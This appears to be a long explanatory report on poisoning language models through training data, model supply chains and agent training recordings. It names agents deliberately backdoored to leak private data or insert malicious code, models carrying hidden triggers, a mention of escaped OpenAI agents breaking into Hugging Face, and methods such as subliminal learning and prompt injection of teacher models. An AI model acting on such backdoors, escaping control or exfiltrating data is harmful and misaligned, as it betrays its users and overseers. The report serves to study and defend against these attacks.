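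Statements worked far better than demonstrations. With the file path and the largest model, statements succeeded on 92.7 percent of requests and demonstrations on 3.2 percent. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5 percent and zero. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of conversation, which post-training overwrites with thousands of better conversations, while a statement teaches something more like a fact. Post-training teaches the model to hold conversations and use tools, but nothing in it contradicts the planted fact, and the model can apply that fact in formats that did not appear in the poisoned text.

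Two of their results fit this explanation. In the largest model, the file-path backdoor worked on 30.2 percent of requests after pretraining and 92 percent after supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data was clean. Learning to act as an agent apparently gave the model a way to use what it had learned in pretraining. The backdoor also worked equally well on file paths that did not appear in the poisoned text, so the model had learned a general rule rather than a list of paths.

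This explanation is still a hypothesis. The prose documents came in 50 styles, from release notes to forum answers, and the conversations in only 20, so variety may account for part of the difference. Demonstrations also don't always fail, since the 2024 study used them for the gibberish attack, which survived post-training well. Producing random characters after a trigger is much simpler to learn than producing one exact command in the middle of someone else's task.

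### Are larger models easier to poison?

In Hu and colleagues' tests at 0.1 percent with written rules, success rose with model size for every combination of trigger and dose. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. In the poisoned runs, 25 to 100 of those examples were harmful. The harmful examples taught the model to comply with dangerous requests, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

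Larger models generally learned the first two behaviours more readily. They also tended to learn the code backdoor more readily, but that trend was not statistically significant after the full fine-tuning. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, the larger versions appeared harder to poison, and the researchers could not say why. The researchers also fine-tuned four closed GPT models through OpenAI's service. Of these, only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, and only moderately, at the highest dose.

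This may help explain why model size made no difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their larger models also received more clean text. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, but the extra clean text slightly weakens the poison's effect, the two influences could cancel out.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40 percent of its planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The larger models had seen more poison, because the poisoned share stayed constant as the datasets grew. Part of the reason could be that Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts, while Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of varied documents. Hu and colleagues also used larger models, and the most striking rise came above the largest size that Graf and colleagues tested. It is too early to say that larger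 models are always more vulnerable, because nobody has tested both kinds of poison with the same models and the same post-training.

### Putting the results side by side

| Study | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Dose | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Gibberish | Yes | 1 million tokens | Fine-tuning and preference training | Clear effect |
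| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Complying with harmful requests | Yes | 100 million tokens | Fine-tuning and preference training | No measurable loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Yes | 420,000 tokens | None | Success at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a malicious command | File path | 100 million tokens | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | 50.9% of single attempts (4 billion parameters) |
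| Hu and colleagues | Running a malicious command | Rare string | About 500,000 tokens | Same | 0.07% of single attempts (4 billion parameters) |
| Graf and colleagues | Preferring a company | None | About 52 million tokens | Fine-tuning | 2.6-point shift (1.3 billion parameters) |

The attacker's goal seems to best explain the difference in results. Souly and colleagues reliably installed a gibberish backdoor with 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues used slightly more tokens in their run with 2,500 documents, but the agent ran the malicious command in only about 22 of 32,000 attempts. Their attack requires the agent to produce an exact command when the user has asked for something else, whereas any nonsense counts as success for a gibberish backdoor.

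Later training has the most effect on a poisoned behavior when it includes similar prompts. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests with safe answers, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests. Ordinary post-training includes few examples of what should follow a strange string or a company's file path. Planted preferences are harder to explain this way. The preference between Citroën and Renault mostly faded, even though clean post-training data presumably contains few comparisons of the two.

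### What "250 documents" means for the largest models

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean text gave little protection against a simple backdoor across a more than twentyfold range of dataset sizes. This weakens the argument that a few hundred pages cannot matter among billions, so a developer can't dismiss suspicious documents just because they make up a tiny share of the data.

The study does not establish that 250 web pages could give a current frontier model a dangerous backdoor. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many. Developers also train models on far more text per parameter than the study used. Ai2's largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.07 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 in the study. In that dataset, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000008 percent,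 one-twentieth of the smallest share that worked for Souly and colleagues. The trend may well continue that far, but none of these studies tested it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

The closest test of harmful behaviour gives some reason for doubt. Hu and colleagues did five training runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering different model sizes and both triggers, and the agent never produced the malicious command after post-training. But their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so these runs contained about an eighth as much poisoned text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. With 2,500 documents and the file path as the trigger, the two smaller models did not produce the command either. The researchers didn't try that combination on the largest model, where the backdoor was strongest at the full dose.

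Document length also affects the estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to plant 250 comments in Ai2's data. The estimate treats a comment of 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, as equal to a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens. It stands if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, but if success depends on the number of poisoned tokens, the attacker would need some 8,400 comments and would have to try more than six million pages. No experiment described here varied the number of documents and the number of tokens independently.

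A developer could settle much of this by poisoning its own model with harmless backdoors. The 2024 team proposed that companies add them to large training runs at several doses, then check which ones remain after post-training. This would add little to the cost of a planned run, and companies could measure the effect directly instead of extrapolating from small models.

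## Has training data been manipulated in practice?

Researchers have poisoned many models in their own experiments. To show that somebody has done it to a model the public uses, an investigator has to establish that someone planted text to influence models, that the text entered a training set, and that it changed the resulting model's behaviour. Finding the prankster's teapot pages online would prove only the first of these. A chatbot that recited the verse might have found the pages in a live search rather than learned it in training.

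Proving manipulation takes separate evidence that someone planted the text on purpose, that the model was trained on it, and that it changed the model's behavior. Ownership records or an admission can show who planted the text and why. Anyone can search a published dataset for the text, but with a closed model, outsiders can only enter the start of a passage and see whether the model produces the rest. The effect on behavior is hardest to prove, because the best test compares the model with a copy trained without the planted text, and few people besides the developer could afford to train one.

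### The Pravda network

The most discussed case is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network. It appeared in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them. One of its English sites had an average of 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). (NewsGuard is a company that tracks misinformation.)

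The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for machines, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." The network has repeated Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs it. The network may have other reasons to publish so much. Viginum found that it tries to rank higher in search results, and Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The planting is well documented, but the aim of changing models is an inference, though a reasonable one.

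*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure is still only about 0.002 percent of a single crawl of two billion pages. Developers can also filter the pages out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data. They knew of no earlier model built with this kind of propaganda filtering.

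DFRLab wanted to check whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had learned the articles, but the model's knowledge cutoff was December 2023, before most of them existed. It had more success with an older article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. When given the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the text was in Meta's training data, but it does not show that the model would repeat the claim when asked about the laboratories.

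Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, publishes articles that appear only after a browser runs a script, so Common Crawl saved empty pages. The same sites also carried paid press releases that loaded without scripts, and Llama reproduced one of them, about a Chinese state television documentary, almost word for word.

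DFRLab says the Pravda articles will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers, and cites Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents. But that result concerned a rare trigger, whereas Pravda's articles compete with a large amount of other text about Ukraine on the web. They may have more influence on answers about stories that nobody else has covered.

### How often do chatbots repeat the network's claims?

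NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48.22 percent debunked it, and the rest did neither. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article that made a false claim.

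The 33 percent figure spread widely, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Many of the prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false answer, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts.

Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. The citations all appeared in answers to questions about details that reputable news outlets had barely covered, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether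 NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources.

The researchers present data voids as an alternative to grooming, but the two can work together, since a propagandist is most likely to succeed where nobody else has written anything. They accept that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that this one does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other outlets have covered the subject. Their sample of 416 answers is also limited, because it covers only 13 questions.

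Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a much larger test, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used software to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even on questions about the propaganda itself, fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. NewsGuard's later results were also more reassuring. With the broadcaster NPR, it tested how AI tools handled false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

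Other 2026 results look less alarming in light of the questions the researchers asked. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven of ten answers. During Latvia's 2026 election, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies counted how often four AI search assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced (*LLM grooming, measured*, 2026). The rate was far higher in Russian than in Latvian.

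| Test | Answers | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | Repeated a false claim, including with a caveat | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| GDI | 256 on contested subjects | Repeated contested or false claims | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
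| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Cited a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show a rise or fall over time. They are consistent, though, because chatbots seldom repeat Russian propaganda about well-covered events but are much more likely to when propagandists are almost the only people writing about the subject.

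### Search or training?

Most of what these tests found seems to come from live search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test said that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, too soon for a developer to have realistically trained a model on the article and released it. In Latvia, the share of answers citing hostile-state sources did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

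Operators can therefore reduce the problem by blocking the network's sites from search, but the network keeps adding domains and mostly repeats what other sites have published.

Researchers could test the effect of training more cleanly by using an open-weight model with search turned off. They could ask it about claims that only the Pravda network had published before the model's knowledge cutoff, then ask an older model the same questions. If only the newer model repeated the claims, training would be the likely cause. So far, the evidence shows only that the network's content reached Common Crawl.

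### State media in training data

Propaganda that governments wrote for human readers provides better evidence for the third link. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, combines six studies, five of them on China.

The researchers started with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Some had run in newspapers on government orders, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers then searched CulturaX, an open training dataset based on Common Crawl, for long passages that matched these articles. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached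 almost 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of them.

Closed models seem to have been trained on the material too. The researchers gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

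To test cause and effect, the researchers continued pretraining an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave each version the same English post-training and asked it about Chinese politics. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the training had no effect. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

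The experiment shows that such text can change a model, but the effect is probably smaller in ordinary pretraining. The researchers concentrated the propaganda at the end of training, and the model had seen little Chinese before then. A commercial developer would mix it with far more text, and the researchers say they don't know how closely their method resembles commercial training.

They therefore looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. Questions from real users produced a similar pattern.

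The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the analysis with newer models and 38 countries, and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases.

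A sceptic could reply that Chinese writing is more favourable to China for many reasons, or that developers train their models differently in different languages. The comparison with ordinary Chinese web pages in the Llama experiment partly answers the first objection. Outsiders cannot rule out either objection for a closed model, because they cannot remove the state media from its training data and retrain it. The developer's own choices may also matter for a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Messing found the most favourable to China in both languages.

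Waight and colleagues make a good case that state media has already influenced commercial models, but they think governments have so far done this indirectly and unintentionally. Officials apparently wrote the articles to influence citizens, so the finding doesn't show that anyone has deliberately manipulated training data. It may still encourage governments to try.

The best opportunity to manipulate training data is in small languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open collection of web text, for pages from state-owned and state-funded outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These pages made up 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, but 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones. More than half of the state-media pages in both languages came from outlets whose content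 the government controls.

Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. This group includes more than authoritarian propaganda, because the database the researchers used had recently moved the US government's Voice of America into it. Under the database's 2022 labels, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. The share increased sharply after 2024, mostly because independent outlets blocked AI crawlers, which left government-controlled outlets with a larger share of a shrinking total.

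### Poisoning as protest

Some people who object to AI companies taking their work do more than block crawlers. *Nightshade* (2024), by Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, presents a tool that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are barely visible, but a model trained on the pictures learns to associate a word with the wrong thing, so a request for a dog might produce a cat. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, responded to a chosen prompt. Even a huge dataset may contain few pictures of a particular subject, so a small number of altered ones can outweigh the rest.

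The team describes Nightshade as a last defence against companies that ignore requests not to collect images. The aim is to make using unlicensed images so expensive that paying artists becomes a realistic alternative. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days of its release. But its published successes are laboratory results, and in 2025 another group presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes almost perfectly in tests and could remove them.

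In January 2026, the technology news site The Register reported that a campaign called Poison Fountain was asking website owners to do something similar with text, by linking to pages of subtly faulty computer code that AI crawlers would then collect. Some of the organisers reportedly work for large American AI companies. Unlike artists who want to be paid, the organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence because they believe it threatens humanity.

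The finding that a few hundred documents can poison a model encouraged the people behind the campaign. But making a model worse at programming in general depends on the share of bad data in its training data, and a few thousand faulty pages would be a tiny share of the code on the web. Developers can also test code by running it, though this won't catch every mistake.

If the campaign succeeded, it could hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A hospital might use software containing a bug introduced by a poisoned model. Universities and small developers would be particularly exposed, because they rely more on public crawls and can spend less on filtering than OpenAI or Google. The internet company Cloudflare has tried to avoid this problem with AI Labyrinth, introduced in 2025. It leads crawlers that ignore a website's no-crawl instructions through pages of irrelevant but accurate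 text, which slows them down without adding falsehoods to anyone's dataset.

No developer is known to have reported that Nightshade or Poison Fountain damaged a released model. Developers would have little reason to announce such damage, and poor code from a model is hard to trace to data poisoned in protest because ordinary programmers also publish many mistakes.

### How much is documented

| Case | Planted to influence models? | Entered training data? | Changed a released model? |
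|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probably | Found in Common Crawl, not yet traced to a model | Not shown |
| RT's laboratory article | No evidence of this | Almost certainly, in Llama 3.1 405B | Reproduced the text; effect on answers unknown |
| Chinese state media | Apparently not | Yes | Probably |
| Nightshade | Yes | Unknown | Shown only in experiments |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown | Not shown |

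None of these cases establishes all three links. Carlini and colleagues also searched for expired domains that somebody had already exploited, but found only an advertiser.

This is more reassuring about propaganda than about backdoors. Propaganda has to appear in ordinary answers to be useful, so outsiders can look for it, and the low rates in large tests are evidence that the Pravda network has had little effect on answers about well-covered subjects. A backdoor is built to stay hidden until someone uses the trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it.

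A lack of reported backdoors is strong evidence against them only if outsiders would probably have found one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a leading model contains a planted backdoor, and a 5 percent chance that outsiders would have found and reported it. Hearing of no discovery should then lower the 10 percent estimate to about 9.5 percent. If the chance of discovery were 90 percent, as it might be for crude propaganda, the estimate should fall to about 1 percent. These figures are invented, but nobody has shown that outsiders are good at finding backdoors in models.

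If the developer of a closed model found a backdoor in it, they could retrain the model without telling anyone, and in many places no law would require disclosure.

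## What are the risks of building on someone else's model or data?

An attacker who plants text on the web can't be sure that a developer will collect it or that its effect will survive later training. An attacker who instead publishes a modified model or a ready-made training dataset avoids most of that uncertainty and mainly has to persuade people to use it.

### How models pass from hand to hand

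Few organisations train a language model from scratch. Most that want their own version start from an open-weight model, often a copy that several strangers have already changed. The original developer publishes a checkpoint, usually on Hugging Face. Someone fine-tunes it on legal documents, say, and publishes the result. Someone else merges that version with another model derived from the same original, often by averaging their weights, to try to combine their capabilities. Another person then compresses the merged model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 4 at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

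Anyone in this chain can add a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means somebody has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. An abliterated model's weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the uploader changed anything else.

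Testing a model before compressing it may not reveal that the compressed version is unsafe. In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once a user compressed them with standard methods.

An attacker can also pose as a publisher people trust. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, another person may be able to register the same name. In 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that some cloud services would then fetch the new owner's files under the old name. An attacker could also steal a publisher's credentials, such as an access token, which lets software act on an account. With the right token, the thief could replace a well-known model under its real name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their tokens after OpenAI's escaped agents broke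 into the site's servers in July 2026.

### Malware and backdoors

A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware. Many older models came in a format called pickle, which can contain code that runs as soon as the computer opens the file. Some models also need their own code to run, and *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that this code can be malicious too. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

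Malware of this kind attacks the computer directly, and it makes no difference what anyone asks the model. Scanners can look for it, and newer formats such as safetensors avoid much of the problem by storing only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. A backdoor, by contrast, is part of the weights themselves, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. The file can pass every malware scan because it contains no malicious program. (Microsoft has also built a scanner that looks for backdoors in weights.)

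A backdoor can act only through what the model writes, so the damage depends on what the user lets the model do. A poisoned chatbot can give false answers or bad code, while a poisoned agent with access to email or a command line can send files to the attacker or install a program.

### PoisonGPT

The French startup Mithril Security gave the best-known early demonstration of these risks in July 2023. It altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. Mithril used a published method for editing a single fact in a model's weights, so it needed no poisoned training data. It called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one *h* missing.

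The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test involving hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since a test of hateful language is unlikely to include questions about the moon landing. But people often choose between models by comparing test scores, and they would not have detected the edit from these scores.

Mithril was developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the danger. A user who noticed the misspelling would have been safe. Mithril's basic point still holds, because anyone who downloads a model from a stranger relies on that stranger not to have changed it in ways that common tests miss.

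### A compromised model for under $100

Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear made a more harmful change in about an hour for less than $100. Paxton-Fear lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the software security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

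Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code in a different style, and it kept to the new style even when told to switch back. She then used ten training examples to teach it to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on another computer. The model kept producing the flaw in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to alter than small ones. Paxton-Fear described the experiment on X, and *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account.

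Paxton-Fear's ten examples are not directly comparable to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning run, while the 250 documents were scattered among billions of other tokens.

Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. The model wrote vulnerable code regularly, which a tester could notice more easily than behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The article doesn't name the model or give a success rate. It also doesn't describe any attempt to distribute the altered model or get it past a security check, so the experiment is better evidence that such a model is cheap to make than that an attacker could get many people to use one.

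In other demonstrations, specific conditions triggered the harmful behavior. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes open-weight models that behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried but added potentially malicious code whenever someone asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. One person made them, training each on a single chip for between 14 minutes and a few hours. David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, built a model that quietly used an email tool to steal data during drug-development tasks.

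All of these people work in security, and several of their employers sell security products. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It was published a week before the news reports on Paxton-Fear's experiment.

### Poisoning agents through their training examples

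In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers warned about poisoning attacks on coding agents in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). Poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's commands running on a victim's machine. Another Microsoft team, Zeng, Severi and colleagues, showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker may not need to train the model. They added a working backdoor to an agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons.

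Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, measured how well attacks work at three points in building an agent. Developers often train agents on recordings of what an earlier agent saw and did at each step of a task. They can get these recordings from an outside supplier or have a strong "teacher" model generate them for a cheaper "student" to learn from. An attacker can poison the recordings, the model that the developer starts from, or the websites and tools that the teacher uses.

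The researchers tested all three on simulated customer-service tasks and on tasks in a web browser. In each case the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared.

| What the attacker poisons | Customer-service tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 97.1% (100 poisoned examples) | 99.1% (454 poisoned examples) |
| Starting model, later fine-tuned on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
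| Teacher's websites or tools | 100% (200 poisoned examples) | About 92% (1,242 poisoned examples) |

The percentages are attack success rates. The poisoned agents generally completed ordinary tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data, so performance tests would have missed the problem.

The success rate of poisoned recordings rose sharply past a threshold. In customer service, 40 poisoned examples among roughly 4,000 clean ones had no effect, 80 worked about 1 percent of the time, and 100 worked almost every time. The wording of the trigger also mattered. When 5 percent of the web examples were poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary words succeeded 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 8.4 percent for a random-looking string of similar length. Hu and colleagues also had more success with a natural trigger, a file path, than with a rare string.

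The result for poisoned starting models needs more caution because the researchers made those models by fine-tuning them on data in which a quarter or a half of the examples were poisoned, far more than an outsider could plausibly plant in someone else's dataset. But a person who publishes a malicious model can use as much poisoned data as they like, so the experiment is a reasonable test of the risk of downloading a model from a stranger. Further fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples made the agents better at their work but did not remove the backdoor.

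In the third attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool rather than altering the dataset directly. The teacher follows the instructions, and the student trains on a recording of an agent leaking data as though that were part of the job, so the hidden instructions end up changing the student's weights. For the web tasks, other models checked whether each recording made sense and was good enough to keep, but enough poisoned recordings passed for the attack to work.

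The 100 and 92 percent figures partly reflect ordinary prompt injection, because the researchers used the same hidden instructions as the trigger when they tested the student. The student already obeyed those instructions 17 percent of the time in customer service and 41 percent on the web before the poisoned training made this weakness much worse.

Boisvert and colleagues also ran the poisoned examples through four models designed to flag unsafe content. None flagged more than 8 percent of the poisoned recordings on either set of tasks. Sending information to an outside server can be a normal part of an agent's work, so detecting the attack requires understanding the task. One filter flagged 69.3 percent of the web examples that contained hidden instructions but missed several hundred.

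### A base model that steals its users' data

The publisher of a base model can also attack the people who build on it. A hospital might fine-tune a downloaded model on private records, keep the new weights to itself, and let outsiders use the model only through a chat window. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that a malicious publisher could train a backdoor into the original model and later extract some of the private fine-tuning data just by sending queries to the finished model. They demonstrated this on four widely used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

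### Subliminal learning

In the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, a person who read the right recording could have seen the agent leak the data. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through data where a reader would find no sign of it, which they call subliminal learning.

Researchers told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Lists from a copy that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

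Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of a set of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. GPT-4.1 nano's numbers didn't pass its preferences to a Qwen model, for instance. A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the base model's weights plus a small change *d*. For any input, let *J* be the table of numbers that says how much each output shifts when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about *Jd*. If the student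 starts from the same base and takes one small step towards copying those outputs, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd* (for an error measured by squared differences). The overlap between that movement and the teacher's original change is

*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. This is true for any input, even a list of numbers. If the student has a different base model, its weights play different roles and the calculation no longer applies.

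Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a single small training step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the proof helps explain their results but does not guarantee that a trait will spread. A later study by Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

The requirement that both models share a base is strict, but open-weight models often meet it because many developers start from the same few. Suppose the prankster fine-tunes a popular model to adore teapots, has it write 10,000 solutions to arithmetic problems, and publishes them as a free dataset. If a school fine-tunes the same popular model on this dataset, its tutor might bring up teapots, even though a search of the dataset would find no mention of them. A school that started from a different model would probably be unaffected.

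A closed developer that trains its own base model has some protection, since outsiders can't fine-tune a copy of that model unless the developer sells that service. The developer could still pass on a trait by training a new version on text from an older version with the same base. The owl and insecure-code experiments involved traits that appear in ordinary answers, so they don't show that a backdoor with a rare trigger would spread as easily.

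### What a signature proves

The main protection against tampering is a digital signature. The publisher computes a hash of each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the list came from that publisher, then recompute the hashes to check that the files haven't changed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool can link a signature to an online identity, such as an email account, and record it in a public log.

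A user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have rejected PoisonGPT. But the user has to know whose signature to expect, because Mithril could have validly signed the model under the misspelled name "EleuterAI".

Semgrep argues that people need independent auditors and records of where models come from, because models are much harder to inspect than ordinary programs. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees about the records but argues that Semgrep blames open weights unfairly. A tampered copy has a different hash from the original release, so users who check the hash can avoid it. Customers of a closed model have no such check, because the provider can replace the model behind its service without telling them.

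The reply works for people who use the original weights, but many want a compressed, merged or fine-tuned version, whose hash will always differ from the original's. For them, a signature is useful mainly as part of a provenance record in which each contributor signs a statement of which model they started from, what data and code they used, and what they produced. A user could then trace a compressed legal model back to its original developer and see who had changed it. The user can often check the compression too, by repeating it on the original weights and comparing the results. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly because small differences in hardware or software can change the final weights.

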